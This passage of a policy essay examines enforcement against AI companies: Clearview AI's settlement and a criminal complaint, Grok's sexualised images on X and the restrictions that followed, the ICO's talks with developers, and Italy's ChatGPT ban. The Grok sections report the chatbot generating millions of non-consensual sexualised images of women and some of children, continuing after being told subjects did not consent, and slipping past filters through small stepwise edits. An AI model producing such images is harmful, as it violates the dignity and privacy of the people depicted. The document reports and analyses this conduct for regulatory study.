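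The two sides agreed on something close to Coffee's equity fine. The class, which covered everyone in the United States whose face was or had been in the database, would receive the value of a 23% stake if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. At a valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth $51.75 million. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval, as long as he did so by the end of September 2027.

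A settlement worth 23% of the company's value is severe, and is a larger share than the average even for the one-time offenders in Lund and Sarin's study. But the settlement placed no new limits on what Clearview could do. It also gave the people in the database a financial interest in the success of the company that had put them there. Two class members objected to this, including Rick Claypool, whose report on repeat corporate offenders was discussed earlier. So did 23 state attorneys general, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*.

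The trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit threw it out on 13 July 2026 because of how the lawyers had divided the money. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the settlement, residents of California, New York and Virginia would get five each, and everyone else would get one. Nobody in the negotiations represented only the people who would get one share. All eight original class representatives had also rejected the deal, and the lawyers had replaced them. The court had no objection in principle to payment through a stake in the company or to the lack of an injunction.

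The case has therefore gone back to the trial court. More than six years after the first lawsuits, the class has received nothing. Whether the parties can agree on similar terms again may depend on Clearview's finances, which the trial judge will have to examine directly this time. Another lawsuit, in California, has a jury trial set for 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

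### Pursuing the managers

Regulators that cannot collect a fine from a company might be able to penalize the people who run it. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. According to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, directors can be liable if they know about violations, have the power to stop them, fail to do so and consciously accept the result. Ignored warnings are useful evidence of what managers knew. After six countries had published decisions against Clearview, its managers could hardly deny knowing about the accusations, though they could still dispute that the law applied.

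On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains that the GDPR lets countries create criminal penalties for some breaches, and that Austria did so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, although some headlines described this one as criminal charges. No charges had been reported by early December 2026.

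Prison is a more personal threat than a fine, and the company cannot serve the sentence for its managers or reimburse them for it. It can still raise their pay to make up for the risk, as in Admati and colleagues' model. The risk is also small for a manager who stays in the United States. Its extradition agreements with European countries usually cover only offences that both countries punish with more than a year in prison, and section 63 carries at most one year. An Austrian conviction would therefore mainly restrict where the managers could travel. That could matter to someone with family or business in Europe, but it seems a small sacrifice for keeping the company going.

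American plaintiffs can reach the managers more easily. They sued both founders and Clearview's general counsel along with the company.

### Pursuing the customers

Clearview's customers are often easier to find than Clearview itself, and better able to pay. In February 2021, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. The police were based in Sweden and had a reputation for obeying the law, so the regulator avoided the trouble that others later had in collecting fines from Clearview. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned the use of AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the web.

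These measures can close the European market to Clearview, but they don't remove Europeans from its database. European regulators have no power over American agencies such as the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which can still search for them. In the United States, some of the original plaintiffs' lawyers had wanted to pursue Clearview's customers as a group, and the California lawsuit names four law enforcement agencies. If that lawsuit succeeds, other police forces may decide that a subscription isn't worth the risk of being sued.

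### Deleting the data or the model

A deletion order removes the benefit of the offence, so it can work even against a company with no money. The US Federal Trade Commission has used such orders in other cases. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. An American agency could enforce a similar order against Clearview, but none has done so.

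The order would have to require Clearview to delete its stored photographs and forbid it from collecting more. Clearview could replace a deleted face-recognition model by training or buying another, then run it over the stored photographs. If it deleted only the photographs, its crawlers could collect many of them again. Deleting only the photographs of one country's residents is harder still, because a photograph rarely shows where a person lives. An opt-out avoids this problem by asking people to send in a picture, but the company then has to keep some record of the face to recognise and exclude it.

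Clearview seems to take the threat seriously. Its lawyers have argued that the British deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That may be an exaggeration, and Clearview has so far survived similar demands in France, Italy and Greece. If the ICO won in court, it would face the same difficulty as those regulators, because the servers are out of its reach and it would have no easy way to check what Clearview had deleted.

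## Grok's sexualised images and the countries that blocked it

Clearview could ignore European regulators because it had no office, assets or customers in the EU. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, had more to lose because Grok is part of X, a social network with users all over the world. Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns both xAI and X. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026, after it had posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. All three had lifted their blocks by 1 February, but researchers were still finding such images on X in March.

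### From a reply to a public image

Grok has an account on X. When users mention it in a reply to someone's post, it answers publicly in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI let it edit pictures. A user could then reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture underneath.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) that making a sexualised image of a real person used to take four steps: finding a specialised tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. Each step deterred some people, and Grok combined all four in a single request.

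Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and over 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. If they contributed to the record, X was profiting from them while the first complaints arrived.

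### Two estimates of the scale

Conger and colleagues at The New York Times analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, another classified those as sexual or not, and the journalists checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about three million of the 4.6 million images from that period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children, and because the group counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear as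 sexualised. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 overall. Because the sample contained so few of these images, chance variation alone would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Both methods classified images by what they showed, so the totals probably include some people who had consented and some who do not exist. Musk has also been in a legal dispute with the Center since 2023, when he sued it over earlier research on X. But the newspaper's separate count supports the Center's main conclusion, and so does a smaller sample from late December. The nonprofit AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images in that sample, and 81% of those people appeared to be women (Computer Weekly).

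Nobody has a comparable estimate for Grok's own website and app, where users make images in private. AI Forensics recovered about 800 items from the website and app and found they were often far more explicit than those on X.

### Warnings in 2025

Journalists reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs. On 19 September the European Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok, which included questions about antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. It is unclear whether the Commission also asked about undressing. Such a request obliges a company to answer but not to change its product. xAI released the image-editing feature three months after the request.

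The Commission also fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and withholding data from researchers. The surge in sexualised images began less than four weeks later. The fine was unrelated to Grok, so it is a poor test of whether fines deter this kind of conduct, but it evidently did not make X cautious in general.

The fine and the request for information both rested on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

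A team that small would fit Kagan and Scholz's incompetent offenders, who break rules because they are badly organised. Vergnolle instead thinks the safeguards were missing because the company prioritised speed, edginess and market value. The explanations overlap, because a company that saves money on safety staff is also choosing not to know about some of its problems.

### The pressure and the restrictions, by date

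The right-hand column gives the next restriction in time, whether or not the pressure beside it was the cause.

| Date | Pressure | Next restriction or promise |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Journalists reported that Grok undressed women in photographs | None before the image-editing feature came out in December |
| 19 September 2025 | The European Commission asked X about Grok | None before the image-editing feature came out in December |
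| 2 January 2026 | French ministers reported the images to prosecutors | 8 January: Grok's account made images only for paying users |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, demanded an explanation | 8 January: Grok's account made images only for paying users |
| 9 January | Britain's prime minister raised the possibility of banning X; Japan asked X for improvements | 14 January: X barred Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing |
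| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | 14 January: the same restriction |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | 14 January: the same restriction |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | 14 January: the same restriction, later that day |
| 15 January | Campaigners asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores; the first prominent lawsuit began in New York | 21 January: xAI had promised the Philippines to remove certain tools |
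| 16 January | The Philippines blocked Grok | 21 January: the same promise |
| 23 January | 35 US state attorneys general told xAI to stop allowing sexual deepfakes | 19 March: image tools on Grok's website and app became available only to subscribers |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened a formal investigation | 19 March: the same restriction |
| 3 February | French investigators searched X's Paris office; Britain's privacy regulator opened an investigation | 19 March: the same restriction |
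| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken the law | By that date, xAI had promised to look for harmful images before anyone complained |

### What the restrictions stopped

The paywall of 8 January greatly reduced the number of images Grok posted, according to Conger and colleagues. But people who did not pay could still edit pictures with a separate button on X, or on Grok's website and app. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz, who audited 43 incidents and argued that the paywall made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

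The law firm Crowell & Moring says the restriction of 14 January also applied to paying users, but only in countries where such images are illegal. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction did not cover Grok's website or app, and it did not remove images already online. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and some pictures remained available at their direct addresses after X had deleted the posts.

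Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, carried out the most thorough test. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected about two million of Grok's public conversations, sampled at random times of day. Grok had made images in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041. An AI model flagged conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced one, and a human reviewer then removed the false alarms. This left 1,526 cases, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. The share was 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured.

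The January estimates of 65% and 41% are not directly comparable with the Delft researchers' 3%, because the January estimates counted any sexualised picture, while the Delft researchers counted only explicit requests about real people. X may also have taken down some of the pictures the researchers could not retrieve. But even if all 1,436 missing cases had been abusive, the share would have been under 6%, so there was probably a real fall. The paywall could explain a fall in the number of images, but it is less clear why it would lower the share that were sexualised. Either the January restriction worked to some extent or the craze had passed.

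Of the cases that got past the restriction, only 5.2% involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, the example X had given when it announced the rule, while 60.4% involved making existing clothes more revealing, often through several small edits that might look harmless one at a time. A filter that judges each request by its wording will miss many of these edits, which may be why the restriction was only partly effective.

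Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images after users had told it that the people in them did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit images of famous women in June, five months after X's promises.

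### Whether blocks worked where warnings had not

People who favour access blocks can point out that X announced its main restriction four days after Indonesia blocked Grok, while press reports and a Commission inquiry had produced no visible change in 2025. The blocks took users away immediately, as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT did in 2023. A fine would have come months or years later, if at all.

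However, X introduced the paywall two days before the first block, when it had received only complaints, bad publicity and letters from officials. The warnings of early January may therefore have had some effect, even though those of 2025 did not. By January, regulators had more power, and people around the world could see the images.

There are also signs that X had Britain in mind on 14 January. That day the prime minister told Parliament he had heard that X was acting to ensure "full compliance with U.K. law", and X's announcement followed. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributes the change to pressure from European regulators. X limited the restriction to countries where the images were illegal, as a company would if it mainly feared liability. The restriction also covered Grok's public account but not its private app, which roughly matches the limits of Ofcom's powers. As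 Ofcom (2026) explained in February, Britain's Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. An image that a chatbot makes for one person in private is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the service must check the user's age.

The match may be a coincidence, because the public images also caused most of the outrage. Britain had threatened a ban, and the possibility of losing X's users there might have worried the company more than the Grok users it had already lost in Indonesia.

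The Philippines offers better evidence for blocking because it blocked Grok two days after X's main restriction. X contacted the government on the day of the block, and within five days xAI had agreed to remove specific tools. Japan made a formal request on 9 January under a law with no penalties and was still waiting for an answer more than a week later. Both countries wanted similar things from the same company in the same month, and the Philippines got a quicker reply, though the two countries differ in many ways besides the block.

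How much the Philippines gained is harder to judge. xAI may have promised something it was already planning. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January because of new safeguards, but these may have been the ones X announced on the 14th. A proper test would involve sending the same requests to Grok from several countries, before and after each block. If Grok became stricter in the Philippines than in similar countries that never blocked it, the block would be the likely reason.

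A national block also does little for people whose photographs are already on X. It stops residents from using Grok, but someone in another country can still alter a Filipino woman's picture and post it where her friends will see it. The governments therefore needed xAI to change the product, and they gave up their leverage before the Delft researchers began collecting data. Ayres and Braithwaite would approve of forgiving a company that cooperates, but tit-for-tat works only if the regulator finds out whether the company has cooperated. Ofcom made some attempt to check in February and March, when its researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert.

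### Pressure on the app stores

Apple and Google could have restricted Grok in every country at once. On 15 January a coalition called Get Grok Gone asked both companies to remove Grok from their app stores, arguing that the companies' own rules prohibited apps that produce such images. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Ed Markey, made a similar request about Grok and X.

An app store can remove an app for breaking its terms without having to prove that the developer broke the law. Removal would have stopped new customers from installing the app, and it would also have affected the private app that X's restriction of 14 January didn't cover. But people could still have used Grok in a web browser, and Apple and Google have a reason to be lenient because they earn money from popular apps.

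The coalition's letters came a day after X's main restriction, so they cannot have caused it. xAI limited the app's image tools to subscribers on 19 March, but that was two months after the letters, and a company might put an expensive feature behind a paywall for purely commercial reasons.

### The company's account and the free-expression objection

X blamed users, saying that anyone who asked Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including permanent suspension. It also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. xAI answered journalists' requests for comment with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His claim does not contradict the Center's estimate, which also counted children in swimwear or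 underwear.

X could have reduced the problem considerably by suspending a few persistent users. In the Delft sample, nine people made a fifth of the confirmed requests, and 170 repeat requesters made more than half. Although X had promised to be strict, it did not stop them from making repeated requests within a five-week period. It may have suspended some of them later.

Musk called Britain's threat to ban X an excuse for censorship and its government "fascist". Anna Paulina Luna, a member of the US Congress, called for sanctions against Britain if it went ahead. The objection to blocking is serious, despite the extreme language. Most people use Grok for things other than sexualised images, such as looking up facts and arguing about politics. The Delft sample contained more than 1,300 public conversations for every confirmed case of abuse, and a block would have stopped them all. The proportion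 of abuse was certainly higher in early January, but even then a block would have cut off many people who had done nothing wrong.

Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. It has said it is unlikely to do so routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. The court must also find that the order is proportionate and would prevent significant harm.

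The objection is much weaker against a rule that only stops Grok from sexualising photographs of real people. Canada's privacy commissioner took a middle position and recommended that the companies suspend the tool until they had proper safeguards, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. But internet providers can usually block only a whole website, not one of its functions. If the company refuses to make the narrower change, a government may have to choose between a block that is too broad and a fine that takes years.

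### Investigations in Europe and North America

Ofcom's investigation was still open at its last update, on 14 October 2026. The regulator had not issued a provisional decision, which must come before any penalty, and aimed to give another update by the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

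The investigation has changed one thing at X. Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography that X was supposed to keep from children. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom reported it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without deciding whether X had broken the law. The fix was probably easy and inexpensive. Ofcom is now concentrating on illegal content, including the sexualised images that led to the investigation.

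Britain also made it a crime, from 6 February, to create such an image or ask for one. Its privacy regulator, the ICO, is examining how X and xAI used people's personal data, including in the development of Grok, which Ofcom cannot investigate. In June the Labour MP Jess Asato sued over fake sexualised images of her.

The European Commission ordered X in January to keep its internal records about Grok until at least the end of 2026, Brussels Signal (2026) reported. The Commission is also formally investigating whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok to its service and did enough to reduce them, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It had not reached a decision by 3 December, more than ten months after the investigation began. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the law over child abuse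 images, which are plainly illegal, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. A ban on "nudification" tools under the EU's AI Act took effect that same week, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules are more useful than enforcing the old ones.

French prosecutors have gone further than most. They added sexual deepfakes to an existing investigation into X's algorithms and data practices. After the search of X's Paris office, they summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation. Vergnolle cites a March report that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If they proved that, X would look much more like Becker's calculating offender than a careless one.

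In the United States, California's attorney general is investigating whether xAI broke state law, but most lawsuits have come from private plaintiffs and a city. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January over sexualised versions of her photographs. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March because a Grok user had altered pictures of them. They asked a California court for damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images, which could affect the company sooner than a fine. Baltimore sued the same month under consumer protection law. Plaintiffs have also accused xAI of training its model on child abuse images.

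In June, five months after opening his investigation, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that X and xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards and had broken federal privacy law. By then xAI had restricted the editing of real people's pictures and agreed to some of his recommendations, but he still considered the companies in violation, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. Dufresne cannot fine them or make them follow the rest of his recommendations, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

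## Privacy regulators' talks in Britain and a temporary ban in Italy

Canada's privacy commissioner, who had no power to fine xAI, got the company to accept some of his recommendations. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, can impose large fines, but it has also relied on talks with most AI developers. In October 2026 it announced that ten of them had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. By contrast, Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, while it was still investigating the company. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and brought it back four weeks later with a new privacy notice and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

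### What the ICO asked for

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began telling developers what it expected in April 2023, when it published questions for them to ask themselves, and it opened a five-part consultation in January 2024, according to the *Information Commissioner's Office response to the consultation series on generative AI*. When the ICO reported the outcome that December, Stephen Almond, its executive director of regulatory risk, complained of "a serious lack of transparency" about training data in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024). This public warning carried no penalty.

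In 2025 the ICO began to supervise individual companies. It picked 11 developers based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Ten of them were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The other was xAI, but the ICO paused its talks with xAI when it opened a formal investigation into Grok.

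Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, lists four things the ICO wants from developers that train models on personal data:

- Identify a lawful basis for using the data.
- Give people meaningful information about it.
- Let people exercise their rights, such as objecting or asking for deletion.
- Show that safeguards materially reduce the risks.

All four were already legal duties in some form, so the ICO was asking the companies to obey existing law and explaining what it thought the law required. Stan says the whole effort took two years. About 22 months passed between Almond's complaint and the announcement.

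### Finished changes and promises

The ICO's ten developers have each either made changes or only said they will. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists the changes as clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards, but does not attribute them to particular companies.

Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products but whose data may be in its training material. The policy now explains the separate purposes for which the company processes personal data when developing a model. The article also reports that Apple has promised to describe why it processes training data, and what safety measures and filters it applies, in its privacy documentation and its "legitimate interests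 assessment". A company writes such an assessment to show that its reasons for using personal data without consent outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

Anyone can check whether Apple has updated a public privacy notice. A legitimate interests assessment is normally an internal document, so outsiders depend on the ICO to read it. Filters are even harder to check, because a company can accurately describe a filter that doesn't catch much. The ICO says it is monitoring progress.

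Some earlier talks changed companies' conduct as well as their documents. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026), the ICO took credit for changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and said its work had stopped some data processing until companies could meet their obligations. In June 2024, for example, Meta paused its plan to train AI on British users' posts after the ICO raised concerns. The talks delayed the training and led to a simpler objection form, but Meta went ahead that September.

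The ICO also wrote that its changes would benefit the estimated 18 million people in Britain who use AI. That figure includes AI users whether or not they have read a new notice or used a new form. The number of objections before and after each change would better show whether the forms matter.

### What stood behind the talks

British data protection law lets the ICO fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO gained more powers in February 2026. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK data watchdog to use new powers* that it could now demand technical reports on AI models and summon witnesses. But the talks had begun the year before, so the new powers can explain only the later concessions.

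The UK regulator had also mentioned enforcement. Hersey (2025), in *Apple, Google, others get UK data protection caution over AI chat summaries*, reported that Apple, Google and other developers could face action if they mishandled personal data in AI-generated summaries. Apple and Google were among the ten that later made commitments.

The ICO's record of fines was less intimidating. Clearview was still contesting its £7.5 million penalty more than four years after the ICO imposed it. In February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab, an American internet company, £247,590 over its use of children's data, according to the ICO's *Objective 1* (2026). Neither case concerned the training of a general-purpose model.

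The investigation into Grok showed the other developers that the ICO would open a formal case against a company in their industry. But the ICO opened that case over sexualised images, so it does not show what happens to a company that refuses to talk.

How likely a fine had to be for these threats to make compliance worthwhile depends on what compliance costs. Suppose a fine would arrive two years after a refusal, and the company discounts future money at 20% a year. The maximum fine is £17.5 million for a small developer and £2 billion for a company with a turnover of £50 billion. The table uses invented compliance costs to show how likely the maximum fine would have to be before complying became cheaper than refusing.

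| Demand | Cost of complying | Chance needed, £17.5 million fine | Chance needed, £2 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a privacy notice | £200,000 | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| Build new filters and objection tools | £10 million | 82% | 0.7% |
| Stop training on personal data from the web | £5 billion | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

If a company fears the maximum fine, even a small chance of it justifies rewriting a notice. If it expects a fine the size of MediaLab's, even the certainty of being fined would not justify the rewrite, because £247,590 in two years is equivalent to about £172,000 today. But an investigation also takes up lawyers' and engineers' time and looks bad to business customers, so a company may reasonably spend £200,000 to avoid one.

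The promises would be more credible if developers expected consequences for breaking them. In its work on children's data, the ICO monitors platforms that have promised improvements but not yet introduced them, and says it is ready to open investigations and take formal action. Poireault reports that it has also given AI developers a general warning that it "will intervene" if a company puts people at risk of harm it could have avoided, or goes ahead with weak safeguards. Too little time has passed since Apple and the others made their promises to show whether the ICO would act on that warning.

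### The order that took ChatGPT offline

On 20 March 2023, a data breach at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Ten days later, on 30 March, the Garante imposed what Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) calls an "immediate temporary limitation". The regulator objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

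The order applied to the processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The company had 20 days to explain what it would do, or risk a fine up to the GDPR's maximum. Its executives met the Garante by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order.

| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI had done by 28 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
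| Explain the use of personal data in training, including data about people who do not use ChatGPT | 30 April | Published a notice and made its privacy policy easier to find |
| Let users and non-users object to training on their data | 30 April | Added a form for people in the EU |
| Correct false statements about people, or delete the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Offered deletion, and said it could not yet make corrections |
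| Stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Relied on its legitimate interests instead |
| Ask existing users their age | On returning to Italy | Added a button to confirm being over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent |
| Introduce proper age checks | Plan by 31 May, system by 30 September | Not yet due |
| Run a publicity campaign in the Italian media | 15 May | Not yet due |

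ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* notes that the new objection form was open to people across the EU, so Italy's order changed the service for several hundred million people.

The order worked quickly even though Italy brought OpenAI very little money. The company later complained that the Garante's €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of about €800,000, so four weeks offline can't have cost it much in direct sales. OpenAI was probably more worried about losing the rest of Europe. Like Clearview, it had no European office at the time, so other national regulators could have issued orders too, and on 13 April the EU's privacy regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

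The Garante used its strongest measure to begin the negotiation that produced the changes. It gave up most of its leverage before OpenAI had to introduce age checks or run the campaign, which were arguably the more demanding conditions. It could have imposed the order again, but that would have been harder to justify once millions of people were using the service and it had publicly welcomed the company's progress.

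### A fine that did not survive

The Garante continued its investigation for another year and a half. Its final decision, dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December, imposed the €15 million fine. The regulator concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failed to inform people properly. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* adds that the decision also covered the unreported data breach and the lack of age verification. OpenAI had to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites, which suggests the Garante thought the public had not learned enough from the campaign it required in 2023.

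A court in Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The annulment cancelled both the fine and the campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a notice from OpenAI's law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

OpenAI won on the question of which regulator should have decided the case. In February 2024 it had made its new Irish company responsible for European users' data. The Garante accepted that Ireland's regulator should deal with any continuing violations and sent it the file, but kept the earlier violations. The court held that the Irish regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority under the GDPR. PPC Land, citing the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, explains that the judge treated OpenAI's other objections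 as "absorbed" by the one about jurisdiction and never examined whether the company had complied with the law. Irish scrutiny of OpenAI continues.

A fine imposed before February 2024 would probably have avoided the problem, and the Garante had more than ten months after the ban to impose one. The delay gave OpenAI a defence it did not have when the investigation began. If other courts agree, a developer under investigation could change its regulator by opening an office elsewhere in the EU. OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to open one in Dublin, as many American technology companies have done, so the timing alone does not prove that it was trying to escape the Garante.

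### Cheap demands or the right style

The ICO stayed near the base of the enforcement pyramid. The Garante began close to the top, with something like a temporary shutdown, then moved down to negotiation and only later imposed a civil penalty. This is nearly the reverse of the pyramid's recommended order. The fine came 20 months after OpenAI changed its service, so it cannot have caused those changes, although the threat of a fine may have helped.

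The two regulators nevertheless obtained similar changes. Developers wrote clearer notices, made it easier to object and documented their reasons for using the data, but they did not have to stop training on personal data from the web. The table also includes Clearview, which received formal orders that would have been far more expensive to obey.

| | Cheap demand | Expensive demand |
|---|---|---|
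| Talks | Anthropic updated a privacy policy | The ICO took developers' legal difficulties over training data to the government |
| Formal order | OpenAI published notices and added an objection form within four weeks | Clearview sent regulators no proof that it had stopped collecting photographs |

What developers conceded seems to have depended more on the cost of the change than on the regulator's style. Britain's talks and Italy's temporary ban both secured only inexpensive changes. Clearview is an imperfect comparison because it had no European customers to lose. Grok's developer, however, did restrict a popular feature under pressure from several governments. An agency that depends on cooperation may also ask only for what companies are likely to accept, so its style may be one reason its demands cost them little.

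Sensitive data is the clearest example of an expensive problem that talks have left open. Data protection law gives extra protection to information about matters such as health, religion and sexuality, and a crawler that copies much of the web will collect a good deal of it. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, calls this "a known problem without a solution", because none of the law's exceptions fits model training neatly. EU regulators have suggested in draft guidelines that collecting such data may be acceptable, but only if the developer's activity resembles a search engine's, the collection is unintentional and hard to predict, and the developer has measures to stop the information from spreading. A developer that could not meet these conditions might have to filter its training data far more strictly, and a privacy notice would not be a substitute for that filtering.

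A regulator's approach does seem to affect how quickly companies act. In Italy, OpenAI did in four weeks roughly what British talks took two years to obtain from ten companies. The Garante's demands were also more specific, and most had deadlines. Lawyers can debate what "meaningful transparency" requires, but it is easy to check whether a sign-up page links to a notice. Because the ban, the deadlines and the specific wording came together, the Italian case can't show how much each contributed. A regulator could test the effect of dated, specific demands by giving them to some developers in a programme like the ICO's and giving the others general ones.

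Both regulators dealt with DeepSeek, which allows a rare comparison. Garante (2026), the Italian regulator's report on its work in 2025, begins with its January 2025 order restricting the Chinese companies behind the chatbot from processing Italians' data. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. By October 2026, DeepSeek was among the ten companies that had made or promised changes in Britain. This might suggest that talks work better than a ban, but DeepSeek had 20 more months to reconsider, and promising to improve a notice would have been a much smaller concession than accepting European jurisdiction.

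### The critics' case and the regulators' reply

Critics of the Italian approach can point out that the case took three years and ended in court with OpenAI owing nothing and other developers still lacking a ruling on whether training on personal data is lawful. The Cross-Border Data Forum subtitled its article "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". A company weighing the next warning might conclude that it can defeat a European fine on procedural grounds.

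In November 2025 more than 70 academics, lawyers and campaign groups asked a parliamentary committee to investigate what they called a collapse in the ICO's enforcement. The regulator has political reasons to be lenient. In January 2026 two ministers asked it to publish a plan for "enabling safe AI-powered innovation" (ICO, 2026). An ICO official presented "light-touch" interventions as a way to help companies launch products that train on users' data (MLex, *AI products getting to market in UK*).

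The ICO admits that current training practices are difficult to reconcile with data protection law. It is discussing the problem with the government and says developers, regulators and ministers must work on it together. A critic could fairly object that companies continue these practices in the meantime, and that the government may change the law to suit them. The ICO expects privacy technology to improve, which would make compliance cheaper, but developers have less reason to pay for that technology if nobody requires them to use it.

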